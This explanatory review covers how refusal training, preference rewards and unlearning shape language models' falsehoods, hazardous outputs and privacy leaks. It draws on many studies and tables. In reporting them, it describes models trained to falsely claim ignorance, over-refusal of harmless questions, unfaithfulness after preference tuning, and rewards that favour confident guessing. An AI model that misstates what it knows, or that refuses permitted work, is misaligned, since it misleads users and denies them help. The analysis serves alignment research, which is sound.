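It is harder to decide which questions to refuse about personal data than about weapons, because the answer often depends on more than the subject of the question. Von Recum and colleagues illustrate their privacy category with a user who asks for the phone number of Toronto's mayor. The model should give the number of the mayor's office, but decline if the user then says they meant the mayor's personal mobile. Both requests concern the same person, so a rule based only on who the person is would either disclose the mobile number or withhold the office number. The category also covers information that is legal to share, such as public records, if sharing it could enable stalking or harassment.

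Yuan and colleagues included private data in their tests of safe completion, with a policy against helping users locate people or disclose sensitive information about them. GPT-5 was safer than o3 in this category, whatever the user's intent. But the category pools public officials with private individuals, so a model could score well on average while protecting one group too much and the other too little. Partial answers are also less useful for private data than for weapons. A general account of how a weapon works can leave out the dangerous steps, but half a phone number is useless to an honest caller, and the name of the town where someone lives may be what a stalker wants. The helpful alternative is usually to suggest another way to reach the person, such as a message through their employer.

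Refusal-aware tuning could make privacy worse. It sorts questions by whether the model answers them correctly, so if the model recites a private number accurately, the example goes into the group whose answers stay as they are. Further training would then reinforce the leak. The model would learn to say "I don't know" about a person whose details appeared once, because it gets them wrong, but would keep answering about someone whose details appeared on fifty people-search pages. This would happen unless the developer first removed private facts from the question set, and the accuracy check can't be used to identify which facts are private.

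Refusal can also hide memorized text without removing it from the weights.

### False claims of ignorance

A developer can also train a model to say "I don't know" in reply to questions it could answer but must not. The phrase sounds less accusing than a lecture on ethics, and users may be less inclined to argue with it. But suppose a model receives 100 questions it cannot answer and 25 it can but must not answer, and replies "I don't know" to all of them. One in five of those replies is false, and users cannot tell which. A woman who asks whether a chatbot has her home address, and reads that it does not, has no reason to ask the developer to delete it. A parent who asks whether two cleaning products give off a toxic gas when mixed may take the reply to mean that no danger is known, when the model declined only because the question resembled one about weapons.

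False claims of ignorance could also spoil training. An "I don't know" label on a question the model can answer correctly is the same kind of mislabelled example that Zhu and colleagues blame for over-refusal. Yona and colleagues likewise warn that such labels teach a model to express uncertainty it does not have. A merged treatment could plausibly cause miscalibration this way. However, the conflicting labels that Zhu and colleagues studied came from the model's lucky guesses and later learning, and whether safety refusals worded as "I don't know" do the same damage remains to be shown.

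The available measurements suggest that models rarely give a false claim of ignorance as the reason for refusing a hazardous request. In the tests by Li and colleagues, 1 per cent of refusals, about 25 of nearly 2,500, cited some inability. That category includes missing tools and the lack of a body or feelings as well as missing knowledge, and some of the claims were presumably true, so false claims of ignorance must have been rarer still. Weidener and colleagues separately coded replies that claim the model cannot do a task when the issue is whether it should. Outside Anthropic's models, the most common reasons for refusal were safety policy, biosecurity and possible misuse. Refusals that give no reason are a much larger problem. They made up 23 per cent of the refusals in Li and colleagues' tests, and they leave the user just as unsure whether the model lacks the answer or is withholding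 it.

Those figures provide little evidence about personal data, where a claim of ignorance is more believable and harder to check. To show that "I don't have her number" is false, a researcher would have to get the same model to produce the number in some other way.

If a model outputs "I must not share that" for people whose phone numbers it has memorized and "I don't know" for everyone else, users can tell from the refusal who is in the training data. Giving the same reply for everyone would prevent this. "I don't know" would work, which is a serious argument for false ignorance here, but the reply would sometimes be false. "I don't give out private individuals' phone numbers" would also work, and it is true whether or not the model has the number and whether or not the person exists.

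Models can be trained to reply differently to different types of request. Ai2's *Broadening the scope of noncompliance* describes CoCoNot, a dataset for training and testing models on this. Some requests call for a direct refusal, others for an admission that the model is unable to comply, and others only for a warning about possible errors. Developers can also train a model to begin each refusal with a hidden marker for its category, then raise or lower the refusal rate for one category without changing the others. Both approaches still use refusal training for all categories, but they need examples that give the correct reason for noncompliance, which public datasets often lack.

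## Experiments with preference tuning

A refusal used in training can include the reason for refusing, but the only signal in preference tuning is which reply a reviewer preferred. Everything the reviewer noticed about the replies is therefore combined into one number, the *reward*.

### How one reward merges several qualities

Suppose a user asks for the birthday of a little-known composer. One reply confidently gives a wrong date, and the other is "I don't know". The reviewer cannot check the date. With invented scores, the reviewer's impressions might be:

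| Reply | Seems helpful | Harmless | Seems accurate | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confident wrong date | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| "I don't know" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.1 |

Under the usual formula, a gap of 0.3 points means that the wrong date wins about 57 per cent of the time, so tuning would make confident guesses more common. Kalai and colleagues found the same incentive to guess in benchmarks, which are graded with an answer key rather than by a reviewer. If the reviewer looked up the date, the wrong reply's accuracy score would fall to 0 and its total to 1.9, and the honest reply would win. The problem is therefore partly the reviewer's lack of knowledge. But the scoring model is trained only on the reviewer's choice, which doesn't show that helpfulness decided it.

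Adding up separately measured scores can also lose information. Many developers now use *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), in which the model writes several replies to one prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average. The push each reply gets is its lead over the average divided by the spread of scores in the group. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, consider two replies that can each earn one point for each of two qualities. If the totals are 0 and 1, the better reply gets a push of 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, it still gets 0.71, although it now has both qualities. Standardizing the scores for each quality separately before adding them doubled the push in the second case to 1.41. *MO-GRPO* (2025) reports a related problem with summed scores, that GRPO favours whichever score varies most.

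### A general preference dataset on older models

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, measured how one general preference dataset affected several faults. They used four models that are now well out of date, Llama-7B and three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. First they trained each model to imitate the preferred replies in about 100,000 examples from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Then they tuned it on preferences, either with reinforcement learning or with direct preference optimization. The average changes, relative to the original models, were:

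| Quality tested | Change | Stage mainly responsible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognizing immoral acts | 31% better | Both |
| Truthfulness | 25% worse | Imitation |
| Privacy leaks | 12% more | Preference tuning |
| Agreement with stereotypes | 150% more | Imitation |
| Toxic language | No clear change | Small effects that offset each other |

The same data made the models better on one test and worse on others, which is evidence that good answers don't depend on a single quality. Falsehoods and leaks both increased, but mainly at different stages, so they probably had different causes. Li and colleagues suggest that comparisons favouring helpful replies made the models more likely to comply with the latest request, even when it conflicted with an earlier instruction to keep something private.

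The improvement in ethics may partly reflect the model saying "yes" more often rather than better moral judgment. All 983 actions in that test were immoral, so "yes, this is wrong" was always the right answer. Li and colleagues explain the stereotype result by a growing tendency to agree with users, since "yes" in that test meant agreeing with a prejudiced statement.

The privacy test is also limited. In a typical prompt, after an instruction that phone numbers were private, the user listed several people's numbers and asked for one of them. Since the user had just supplied the number, repeating it revealed nothing new. The test measures whether a model follows a confidentiality instruction, but not whether it recites numbers memorized in training. No test measured hazardous knowledge. Toxicity here means offensive language, so polite instructions for making a nerve agent would probably be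 rated non-toxic.

### What newer models show

Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, ran similar tests on newer models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They studied training for step-by-step reasoning instead of preference tuning, so their results show how later training can shift the faults but not what preferences do. In one method, the model imitated written reasoning. In another, called *distillation*, it learned from a stronger reasoning model. The average results, in per cent, were:

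| Behaviour | Original models | Imitating reasoning | Distillation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaked personal data despite examples of declining | 22.4 | 82.7 | 5.1 |
| Declined questions about events after its training data ended | 24.5 | 77.4 | 8.2 |
| Declined harmless moral questions | 0.5 | 82.7 | 32.0 |

The models that imitated written reasoning declined most ordinary questions but still gave out personal data in four cases out of five, so a general tendency to refuse did not protect privacy. Distillation reduced leaks but made models less likely to state that they lacked recent information. In a separate comparison, it also lowered the safety score on harmful requests from 80 to 20 per cent. The same treatment therefore reduced one kind of defect and worsened the other two, at least in these small models.

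Preference tuning can also lead a model to make false statements about the material it is working on. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested models on paired tasks in which faithfulness to the task either agreed or conflicted with their alignment training. Every aligned model was less faithful when the two conflicted, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. The gap was at most 6 points in models trained only by imitation and without explicit safety examples, and it was consistently larger after preference tuning.

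### A separate value for "I don't know"

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of giving abstention its own reward. Their two-valued reward gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an error or an abstention. Their three-valued reward is the same except that it gives 0 for an abstention.

If a model writes one wrong answer and one "I don't know", the two-valued reward gives both −1, so GRPO reinforces neither. The three-valued reward scores the "I don't know" higher, so GRPO reinforces it. If the model instead writes two correct answers and one "I don't know", the "I don't know" scores below the average three-valued reward of 0.67, so training discourages it. The three-valued reward therefore trains the model to abstain on questions it gets wrong but not on those it can answer.

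They trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The results for Llama-3.1-8B without any documents to consult, as percentages of right and wrong answers, were:

| Test | Before training | Two-valued reward | Three-valued reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CRAG | 40.1 right, 44.5 wrong | 42.8 right, 57.2 wrong | 38.7 right, 16.3 wrong |
| Natural Questions | 43.9 right, 49.2 wrong | 47.4 right, 52.6 wrong | 43.8 right, 30.9 wrong |
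| HotpotQA | 34.0 right, 53.9 wrong | 40.2 right, 59.8 wrong | 33.2 right, 18.9 wrong |
| MuSiQue | 10.5 right, 64.7 wrong | 16.4 right, 83.6 wrong | 8.2 right, 16.0 wrong |

The two-valued reward gave the highest accuracy of any method on all four tests, but the model stopped abstaining altogether. On average, the three-valued reward gave about 6 fewer right answers and about 43 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than the two-valued reward. Compared with its untrained version, Llama lost only about 1 right answer per 100 questions with the three-valued reward, but Qwen2.5-7B lost 4 of its 23, so abstaining still reduced the number of right answers.

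Refusal-aware tuning, which relabels questions the model gets wrong, did worse in the same comparison. Llama then answered 20 per cent of questions correctly and 34 per cent incorrectly on average. When Wei and colleagues supplemented the three-valued reward with fixed labels for the questions the model could not answer, the overall results got slightly worse. They suggest that such labels go out of date as the model learns, much as Zhu and colleagues found for refusal training.

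The rewards determine how sure a model should be before it answers, as in the grading rule that Kalai and colleagues propose. A reward of 0 for abstaining sets the threshold at 50 per cent, −0.5 lowers it to 25 per cent, and +0.5 raises it to 75 per cent. On CRAG with documents supplied, the model abstained on 15, 24 and 34 per cent of questions as the reward rose from −0.5 to 0 to +0.5. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is best, but they judge this mainly by right answers minus wrong ones, the same measure as the reward with abstention set to 0. A developer of a medical assistant might reasonably prefer +0.5.

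The method depends heavily on the grader, which was normally another language model that judged whether an answer matched the reference. When a simple rule-based check replaced this grader, the trained model abstained on almost everything and got essentially no answers right, presumably because the check marked too many correct answers as wrong.

Like that grading rule, the three-valued reward has no term for danger or privacy.

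### Rewards for stated confidence

Instead of making a model abstain, a developer can reward it for stating how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give a confidence between 0 and 1 with every answer. With a correct answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the reward is:

reward = correctness − (confidence − correctness)²

Suppose an answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right. If the model states a confidence of 1, its expected reward is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it states 0.6, its expected reward is 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36, the highest possible for that answer. In general, a model that correctly states its chance *p* of being right has an expected reward of *p*², so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

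A logarithmic penalty, for example, could spoil this. An answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right, given with 60 per cent confidence, would have an expected reward of about −0.07. The model could get a higher reward, exactly 0, by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0.

They compared this reward with one for correctness alone, using Qwen2.5-7B and a version of HotpotQA with some of the necessary evidence removed. The new reward gave nearly the same accuracy (62.1 per cent, against 63.0) but a much smaller average gap between confidence and accuracy (0.03, against 0.37). On six unfamiliar tests, the gap was 0.40 before any training, 0.21 after training with the new reward and 0.46 after training for correctness alone, which had therefore made the model's confidence less trustworthy outside the training task.

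Discrimination improved less than calibration. On HotpotQA, the AUROC rose from 0.50, which is no better than chance, to 0.69, slightly below the range that Yona and colleagues report for factual questions. The model still answers every question, so about 38 per cent of its HotpotQA answers remained wrong, although the warnings that came with them improved.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that, in such training, a model can learn only from confidence values it already produces. If the model writes "95 per cent" every time, there is no lower value to reward.

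### Rewards for keeping information private

A reward for privacy needs information that an answer key does not contain, such as who may receive each detail. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (Lan, Inan and Abdelnabi, 2025) trained models on synthetic scenarios based on Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. The improvements carried over to PrivacyLens, a human-annotated test of whether AI assistants leak private information. The reward compared the model's output with lists of text strings, which works for a phone number but could miss a paraphrased medical condition.

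The choice of privacy reward strongly affects overreach. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) compared several rewards and found that models trained with a learned scoring model leaked less but left out information the task required in 59 to 70 per cent of cases, probably because the scoring model gave more weight to leaks than to omissions. A reward that used annotations of each case also reduced leaks, generally without the extra omissions.

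Merging privacy with helpfulness causes the opposite problem. *PrivAct* (2026) points out that when a developer adds the two scores, a model can make up for a small leak with a large gain in helpfulness. Its alternative counts helpfulness only if nothing leaks, and it penalizes small leaks disproportionately. For example, if the penalty were the square root of the share of private details leaked, the penalty for leaking 4 per cent would be 0.2 instead of 0.04.

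A model can also reveal a private fact without mentioning it. An assistant that buys prenatal vitamins lets the shop infer that its user may be pregnant, even if its messages never mention a pregnancy. *Indistinguishable Agents* (He, Hou et al., 2026) trained assistants on pairs of situations that differed only in the private fact. The reward was success at the task minus a measure of how well an observer could tell which situation was real. This removed leaks that other privacy rewards had missed, and the assistants still completed their shopping and messaging tasks.

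Yang, Liu and Li (2026), in *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, tried to combine the goals in the simplest way, by adding privacy examples to an ordinary preference dataset. The preferred reply kept an invented identifier secret and the rejected one revealed it. In a model with 270 million parameters, adding more privacy examples made the identifiers less probable but also lowered the model's accuracy at picking the more harmless of two replies from 46.1 to 42.7 per cent. Accuracy on helpfulness hardly changed. The decline in accuracy on harmlessness did not recur consistently in a model with 2 billion parameters.

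This result is weak evidence of a trade-off, because both models started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. It is also weak evidence about memorized data, because the comparison model had never seen the identifiers. The experiment shows that tuning can make particular strings less likely, but not that it can undo memorization.

Developers can also try to protect privacy with instructions, without further training. Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-5's privacy violations rose from 0.1 to 9.6 per cent as the number of tasks grew from 1 to 40. Asking models to be careful about privacy made them share everything or nothing. More structured instructions can work better. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* reports that a prompt to check each flow of information reduced leaks by OpenAI's o3 from 17.4 to 7.3 per cent on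 one version of PrivacyLens.

### One algorithm or one objective

A defender of shared treatment can accept that a single overall preference is a poor guide and still propose that one training method could address all three faults, with separate scores for truth, danger and privacy. The experiments give this proposal considerable support. Wei and colleagues, Damani and colleagues, and He and colleagues all used forms of GRPO, and each group either reduced the fault it targeted or improved the stated confidence that warns readers of it.

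Separate scores can also improve together. In *ORPG*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used one scoring model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Their method calculates the change to the language model's weights that would raise each score. If the two changes conflict, it removes from each the part that would lower the other score, then adds the remaining changes together. In Qwen3-4B, average helpfulness reached 5.59, compared with 5.17 for the best competing method, and harmlessness reached 6.90, compared with 6.46. These scores appear to come from the same scoring models used in training, so part of the gain may come from adapting to those scorers.

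Fang and colleagues used the same method to make a model better at mathematics while limiting the length of its answers. They changed what the scores measured and gave correctness priority over length. Their work shows the difference between a *shared algorithm* (one procedure for turning scores into weight changes) and a *shared objective* (one standard for what makes a reply better). The evidence supports a shared algorithm much more strongly than a shared objective.

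| Study | Basis of the reward | False outputs | Hazardous outputs | Privacy-violating outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues | General preference | More | Not tested | More |
| Wei and colleagues | Right, abstained or wrong | Far fewer | Not tested | Not tested |
| Damani and colleagues | Correctness and confidence | Similar number of errors, better warnings | Not tested | Not tested |
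| Fang and colleagues | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Not tested | Better harmlessness score | Not tested |
| Yang and colleagues | Preferences with privacy examples | Not tested | Mixed harmlessness results | Invented identifiers less probable |

None of these studies trained a model against all three faults and then measured all three, so a developer cannot yet know how well the separate scores would work together. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) comes close for hazardous and false outputs. It sums separate scores for safety and for answering sensitive but permissible requests, and gives a total of zero to a reply that pretends to have looked up a safety rule. That penalty covers false claims about the model's own actions, but not factual errors such as a wrong birthday.

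A single reward could in principle cover all three faults, as long as the developer supplied separate information about truth, danger and entitlement, so objecting to any use of one number goes too far. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, the two-valued and three-valued rewards were both single numbers, but the three-valued one worked better because it gave different values to errors and abstentions.

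Standardizing each score separately does not determine which should take priority when they conflict. Suppose a stranger asks for a private person's phone number, and a model writes three replies. Two give the correct number and one declines. The accuracy scores are 1, 1 and 0, and the privacy scores are 0, 0 and 1. Every reply has a total of 1, so the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. Liu and colleagues cite this pattern of scores as one whose differences separate standardization preserves. But the two sets of standardized scores are exact opposites, so with equal weights they still cancel out.

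The developer has to decide that privacy comes first, for instance by counting accuracy only when a reply leaks nothing private. Liu and colleagues found that such a condition worked better than giving the more important score a larger weight, although they tested it on mathematics and answer length. Under this condition, a reply that refuses to give a stranger the private number scores higher than one that reveals it, while replies to a request for the library's number are ranked by accuracy.

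## Experiments with unlearning and data removal

Unlearning can work from bad replies alone, whereas preference tuning also needs better replies to compare them with. A developer therefore needs few resources to apply unlearning to any fault for which examples exist. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, made the most direct case for treating the faults together. Their examples were harmful replies, recited copyrighted text, hallucinations and the data of users who withdraw their consent. They wrote that although these tasks look different, "the central technical question is identical", namely how to remove the effect of training samples quickly.

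### One method for three kinds of output

Their method builds on gradient ascent. At each step:

new weights = old weights + step size × gradient of the penalty

The gradient is the direction in which the training penalty on a text rises fastest. Ordinary training subtracts it instead of adding it.

Yao and colleagues used ascent alone on OPT-1.3B, a small open model. After about 200 batches of harmful examples, the penalty on those examples had risen above 60, but the model still gave harmful replies. After about 1,000 batches, it answered harmful prompts with blank space or gibberish, but it also wrote nonsense in reply to ordinary questions. When asked which language all people in Europe speak, it repeated the heading "Answer" over and over.

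They therefore added two terms to the quantity that training minimizes:

total = −*a* × penalty on the unwanted reply + *b* × penalty on unrelated replies + *c* × change on ordinary prompts

The second term trains the model to answer a harmful prompt with a randomly chosen harmless reply, which helps keep its output grammatical. The third measures how much the new model's predictions on ordinary prompts differ from the original model's, using KL divergence, which is zero when the two agree exactly. The numbers *a*, *b* and *c* set the weight of each term.

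The results for OPT-1.3B, in per cent, on prompts that the researchers had not used for unlearning, were:

| Unwanted output | Before | Without unrelated replies | With unrelated replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful replies | 53 | 3 | 7 |
| Leaked *Harry Potter* text | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| False answers | 60 | 9 | 10.5 |

For the copyright test, they first trained the model on a *Harry Potter* novel, so they knew that the text was in its training data. They named privacy as a use for the method but did not test that use. Reciting the novel is the behavior in their experiments most similar to reciting a private phone number.

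Yao and colleagues also compared unlearning with a full course of preference tuning on the same harmful examples. Preference tuning left 7.5 per cent of replies to new prompts harmful. Unlearning did at least as well and took about 2 per cent of the computing time. This is a strong argument for unlearning if a developer has little money and mainly wants dangerous replies to stop. Yao and colleagues accept that nonsense is the best result to expect from bad examples alone, because those examples don't show what a good reply looks like.

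When a fixed refusal replaced the unrelated replies, the model gave harmful replies to 3 per cent of new prompts and otherwise wrote readable English. This version is close to refusal training, with additional training against the harmful text.

### Falsehoods with nothing to forget

The result for false answers is weaker than it looks from the percentages, because the model had mostly stopped answering and was largely repeating the same characters. On new misleading questions, the share of distinct tokens in its replies fell from 84 per cent to 1 per cent, or to 13 per cent with the unrelated replies added. The scoring counted a reply as false only if it was clearly closer to a listed wrong answer than to the right one, so a row of identical characters would usually not be counted as false.

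Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they wanted the model to avoid wrong answers, not to give right ones, and that it only had to learn which questions to leave unanswered. The questions for unlearning came from a dataset of deliberately misleading questions and the ordinary ones came from TruthfulQA, so the model could tell them apart by style. A plain question about a little-known composer's birthday isn't written in that misleading style, so the model would presumably still invent a date. The third term may even have preserved some falsehoods, because it held the model to its original predictions on TruthfulQA, including any misconceptions it already repeated.

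The claim that the tasks share one technical question fits the novel well. The model recites the novel because it trained on it, and a developer can ask how to undo the effect of that training. An invented birthday is different because, as Kalai and colleagues showed, the model invents it for lack of training text. Developers therefore have no text to delete and no sample whose effect they could remove. They can still make the model unlearn its own wrong answer, and Yao and colleagues did not assume that the false answers in their experiment had ever been in the training data.

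Popular misconceptions are an exception, because the pages that spread them are training samples in the ordinary sense, and dropping those pages could help.

### Removal against suppression

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, argue that much of the confusion about unlearning comes from using one word for both removing information from a model's weights and suppressing its outputs.

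Deleting a page and training a new model from scratch guarantees that the page has not influenced the new weights. Some methods give the same guarantee with less retraining, but they usually require a special training procedure from the start, so developers cannot apply them to an existing model. Others alter the finished model and come with a proof that, under certain assumptions, it probably resembles a retrained one. Researchers have developed nearly all of these last methods for classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels, and the methods are not easy to adapt to models that write text.

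Most unlearning methods for language models suppress outputs, with no guarantee. Some train the model further to make certain outputs less likely, as in the experiments on OPT-1.3B, and others use filters to check the text before a user sees it.

Bogen and colleagues describe five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what it does. Applied to a private phone number and a nerve agent, they look like this:

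| Mismatch | Private phone number | Nerve agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suppressing outputs does not remove data | A filter blocks the number, but the weights still hold it | The model declines, but still has the chemistry |
| Removing data does not reliably suppress outputs | The model happens to produce the same digits | The model works out a method from ordinary textbooks |
| A model is not the same as its outputs | A user supplies details about a person, and the model infers more | A user supplies a recipe, and the model explains it |
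| Outputs are not the same as their uses | A harmless detail helps a stalker | One ordinary reaction completes a weapon |
| Unlearning has side effects | The model also loses the library's number | The model also loses some pharmacology |

These mismatches matter differently for privacy violations and hazardous outputs. If someone objects that a company trained on their data without permission, removing the data answers the objection even if the model can still guess things about them. Nobody has a comparable claim over a weapon recipe. The concern there is whether the model can help build the weapon, and the source of its knowledge matters little.

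It is hard to decide what to delete, whether the information is private or hazardous. A request to delete one person's photographs may not specify whether to include family pictures or pictures with the person in the background. For hazards, the range of material that might need deleting is even wider. Bogen and colleagues point out that someone could derive formulas for toxic molecules from a high-school chemistry course, and few developers would want a model that knows no chemistry.

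Suppression can create its own privacy problem, because a filter that blocks a woman's phone number may need a copy of the number to compare with the output. Her request to be forgotten would then add her number to another list.

### Taking away a dangerous capability

Unlearning a hazard succeeds if the model can no longer supply the dangerous knowledge. The usual test is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security. In *Forget What Comes Next*, Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) applied an unlearning method called PINT to Llama-3-70B and tested it on the computer security questions. The model's accuracy fell from 53.0 to 27.6 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. Its accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge fell by only 0.2 points, to 75.0 per cent.

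If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, its score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. By this measure, the fall in score from 53.0 to 27.6 per cent means that the share of answers the model knew fell from about 37 per cent to about 3 per cent.

In *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) edited a smaller model to forget economics, a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. Its score on economics questions fell from 60.2 to 14.2 per cent, well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A score that low is not better evidence of forgetting than a score of 25 per cent, because the edited model may have recognized some of the right options and avoided them, or often failed to choose an option at all.

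WMDP is also only a proxy. It leaves out the most sensitive information, and a multiple-choice test does not show whether a model could help someone through a long laboratory procedure. Further training can bring unlearned knowledge back, sometimes even when the new text is unrelated to the hazard.

Developers can avoid that problem, at least in part, by filtering the pretraining data so that the model never learns the dangerous material. Some of this material is easy to identify, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus. Filtering is harder when texts are harmless individually but dangerous in combination. Bogen and colleagues illustrate this with CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but did include people's own photographs, some of them from Disney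 World. Given the prompt "Mickey Mouse", the model produced a recognizable image of the character. Similarly, a language model that was never trained on a weapons manual may still infer part of its contents from other texts.

A filtered model can also work with text that a user supplies. If a user pastes a recipe for a toxic molecule into the prompt, the model can use its general knowledge of chemistry to explain the difficult steps, and its answer might be the same as an unfiltered model's. WMDP would not measure this because its questions come without such documents. Filtering is therefore likely to hinder a beginner who has no recipe more than a trained chemist who has one and is stuck on a single step.

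### Taking away one person's influence

For personal data, one common standard is that the model should behave as if it had never seen the person's data. Checking this would normally mean retraining a large model without that data, but TOFU, a widely used test, avoids this. Researchers train a model on questions and answers about fictitious authors, then try to make it forget some of the authors. Because the authors do not exist, a comparison model trained without the ones to be forgotten has no information about them.

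Shkabrii and colleagues carried out a modern counterpart to the work of Yao and colleagues, using TOFU along with tests on hazards and copyrighted text. On a scale where 1 means reaching the target without losing other abilities, PINT averaged 0.95 over eight tests, and the best of six other methods averaged 0.90. This is good evidence that one algorithm can handle both hazards and personal data. But the researchers had to set a different target for each kind of content. On WMDP the target was the score a model would get by guessing, and on TOFU it was the behaviour of the retrained model. They tried about 2,400 settings across all the methods and tests. None of the tests measured whether the model stated fewer falsehoods.

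PINT works on the model's internal state just before it predicts each token. In a text that the model has memorized, that state carries information about which token comes next, and PINT trains the model until it carries as little as possible. The researchers proved a limit on how much the model can then recite:

share of tokens predicted − share expected by chance ≤ *C* × √dependence

The "dependence" is zero when the internal state carries no information about the next token, and *C* varies with the model. In one example, the original model correctly predicted all nine counted tokens in a sentence saying that an author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. After unlearning, the model missed "florist", "game" and "developer", so its share of correct predictions fell to 6/9. The formula subtracts the share expected by chance because common words such as "was" remain easy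 to predict.

This limit is weaker than the guarantee from retraining. It applies only to a particular finished model, once someone has measured both quantities. It also covers only the last layer, so earlier layers could still hold the information. Shkabrii and colleagues say that formal guarantees for language models are still hard to obtain.

The strongest evidence that PINT removes data comes from a statistical test that does not depend on what the model writes. Researchers add random noise to some training examples, run the unlearning method, and check whether the model still carries a trace of that noise. PINT made the trace undetectable while keeping 91 per cent of the model's performance on ordinary text, compared with 63 per cent for the best alternative.

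Removing what a text says can reduce a model's usefulness much more than removing its wording. In a test with BBC news articles, a model treated with PINT was as poor at reciting the articles word for word as a model retrained without them, and it kept 91 per cent of its usefulness. Every method reduced the model's usefulness by at least a third when it was used to make the model answer questions about the articles as poorly as the retrained one. A private phone number is a fact as well as a string of digits, so a test of exact recitation may make a leak look easier to fix than it is.

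Unlearning one fact about a person can also make a model forget others. Shkabrii and colleagues taught a model the occupations and university subjects of 1,024 fictitious people, then tried to make it forget the occupations of 256 of them but keep their subjects. A popular method called RMU, which pushes the model's internal states for unwanted text towards a single random point, reduced accuracy on occupations almost to chance, but it also reduced accuracy on subjects from 99 to 19 per cent. The PINT method kept accuracy on subjects at 97 per cent.

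Even if unlearning removed exactly the intended facts, it would not satisfy contextual integrity, because a clinic's assistant that has unlearned a patient's number cannot give it from memory to a nurse who should have it. Unlearning therefore suits only information that nobody should get from the model.

### How unlearning creates falsehoods

After a fact has been completely removed from a model, the model may generate a false replacement. When Shkabrii and colleagues asked the retrained model about the parents of the florist's son, it described the father as a respected doctor and the mother as a distinguished military officer. The PINT model described them as an actor and a professor of literature. Both replies count as successful removal because neither contains anything from the deleted data, but both are also confident falsehoods about the author's family.

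The theorem by Kalai and colleagues gives a reason to expect this. If the only obituary that mentions a person's birthday is deleted from the training data, the model can no longer learn the date, and a model that imitates ordinary text will usually guess one. Eldan and Russinovich's early attempt to make a model forget the *Harry Potter* books produced similar inventions. Yao and colleagues report that a model treated this way might describe Harry Potter as an actor, a writer or a director.

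Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say*, tried to stop models from inventing such replacements. They compared several methods on TOFU. One question asked where Evelyn Desmet, a fictitious author born in Brussels, was born. ULD, which subtracts the predictions of a small assistant model trained on the unwanted facts, made the model answer London. Another method produced a garbled sentence that still called her a Belgian author, which gave away part of the fact. Gradient ascent combined with ordinary training produced a fragment about a lonely survivor on a post-apocalyptic earth.

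Their own method changes how the model distributes its attention over earlier tokens. They estimate a token's importance by hiding it and measuring how much less certain the model becomes. For facts the model should forget, they reduce the attention on important tokens by a chosen fraction, then rescale all the weights so the total remains 1. If "hairdresser" receives half the attention, an 80 per cent reduction lowers its weight from 0.5 to 0.1, and rescaling brings it to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or about 17 per cent. They train a small add-on to reproduce this pattern and to strengthen attention on important tokens in texts the model should remember.

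With this method, the model answered "Nobody knows" to the question about Desmet. GPT-4, which graded the replies, found no leaks or invented facts in the model's answers to the original questions. When the researchers reworded the questions or added noise, 5 to 7 per cent of replies contained invented facts. Accuracy on other authors rose by 6 points, to 76 per cent, and accuracy on real-world facts fell by 3 points, to 80 per cent. With ULD, these scores fell by 14 and 33 points respectively.

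Even without inventions, the replies were not necessarily honest. In another case, the model began to say when an author was born and then produced garbled text. "Nobody knows" is also false if taken literally about a real person, because she and her family know where she was born. Tan and colleagues describe their method as suppression and warn that traces of the facts may remain in the model. They also found it less effective on ordinary web data, which contains e-mails and fragments of code, than on TOFU's tidy biographies. Leaked personal data often comes from such web data.

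Their results show that forgetting data and not making things up can conflict badly as standards of success. TOFU's "forget quality" measures how closely a model resembles one retrained without the data. ULD scored 0.89 on this measure and attention shifting only 0.17, although ULD was the method that falsely placed Desmet in London. A developer who chose by forget quality would therefore choose the method more likely to make things up.

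The conflict is easiest to see with the florist. Suppose that a developer unlearns the father's occupation and a user then asks for it:

| Reply | Keeps the fact private? | Like a model that never saw it? | Honest? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "A florist" | No | No | Yes |
| "A doctor" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Blank space | Yes | No | It states nothing false |
| "I don't know" | Yes | Not usually | Only if the fact has really gone |

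The reply "I don't know" is true if unlearning removed the information, but may be false if unlearning only suppressed it. "I don't give out information about private individuals" is true in both cases, but teaching a model to give this reply requires refusal training as well as unlearning. Shkabrii and colleagues left fixed replies out of PINT because further training on ordinary data can undo a learned refusal.

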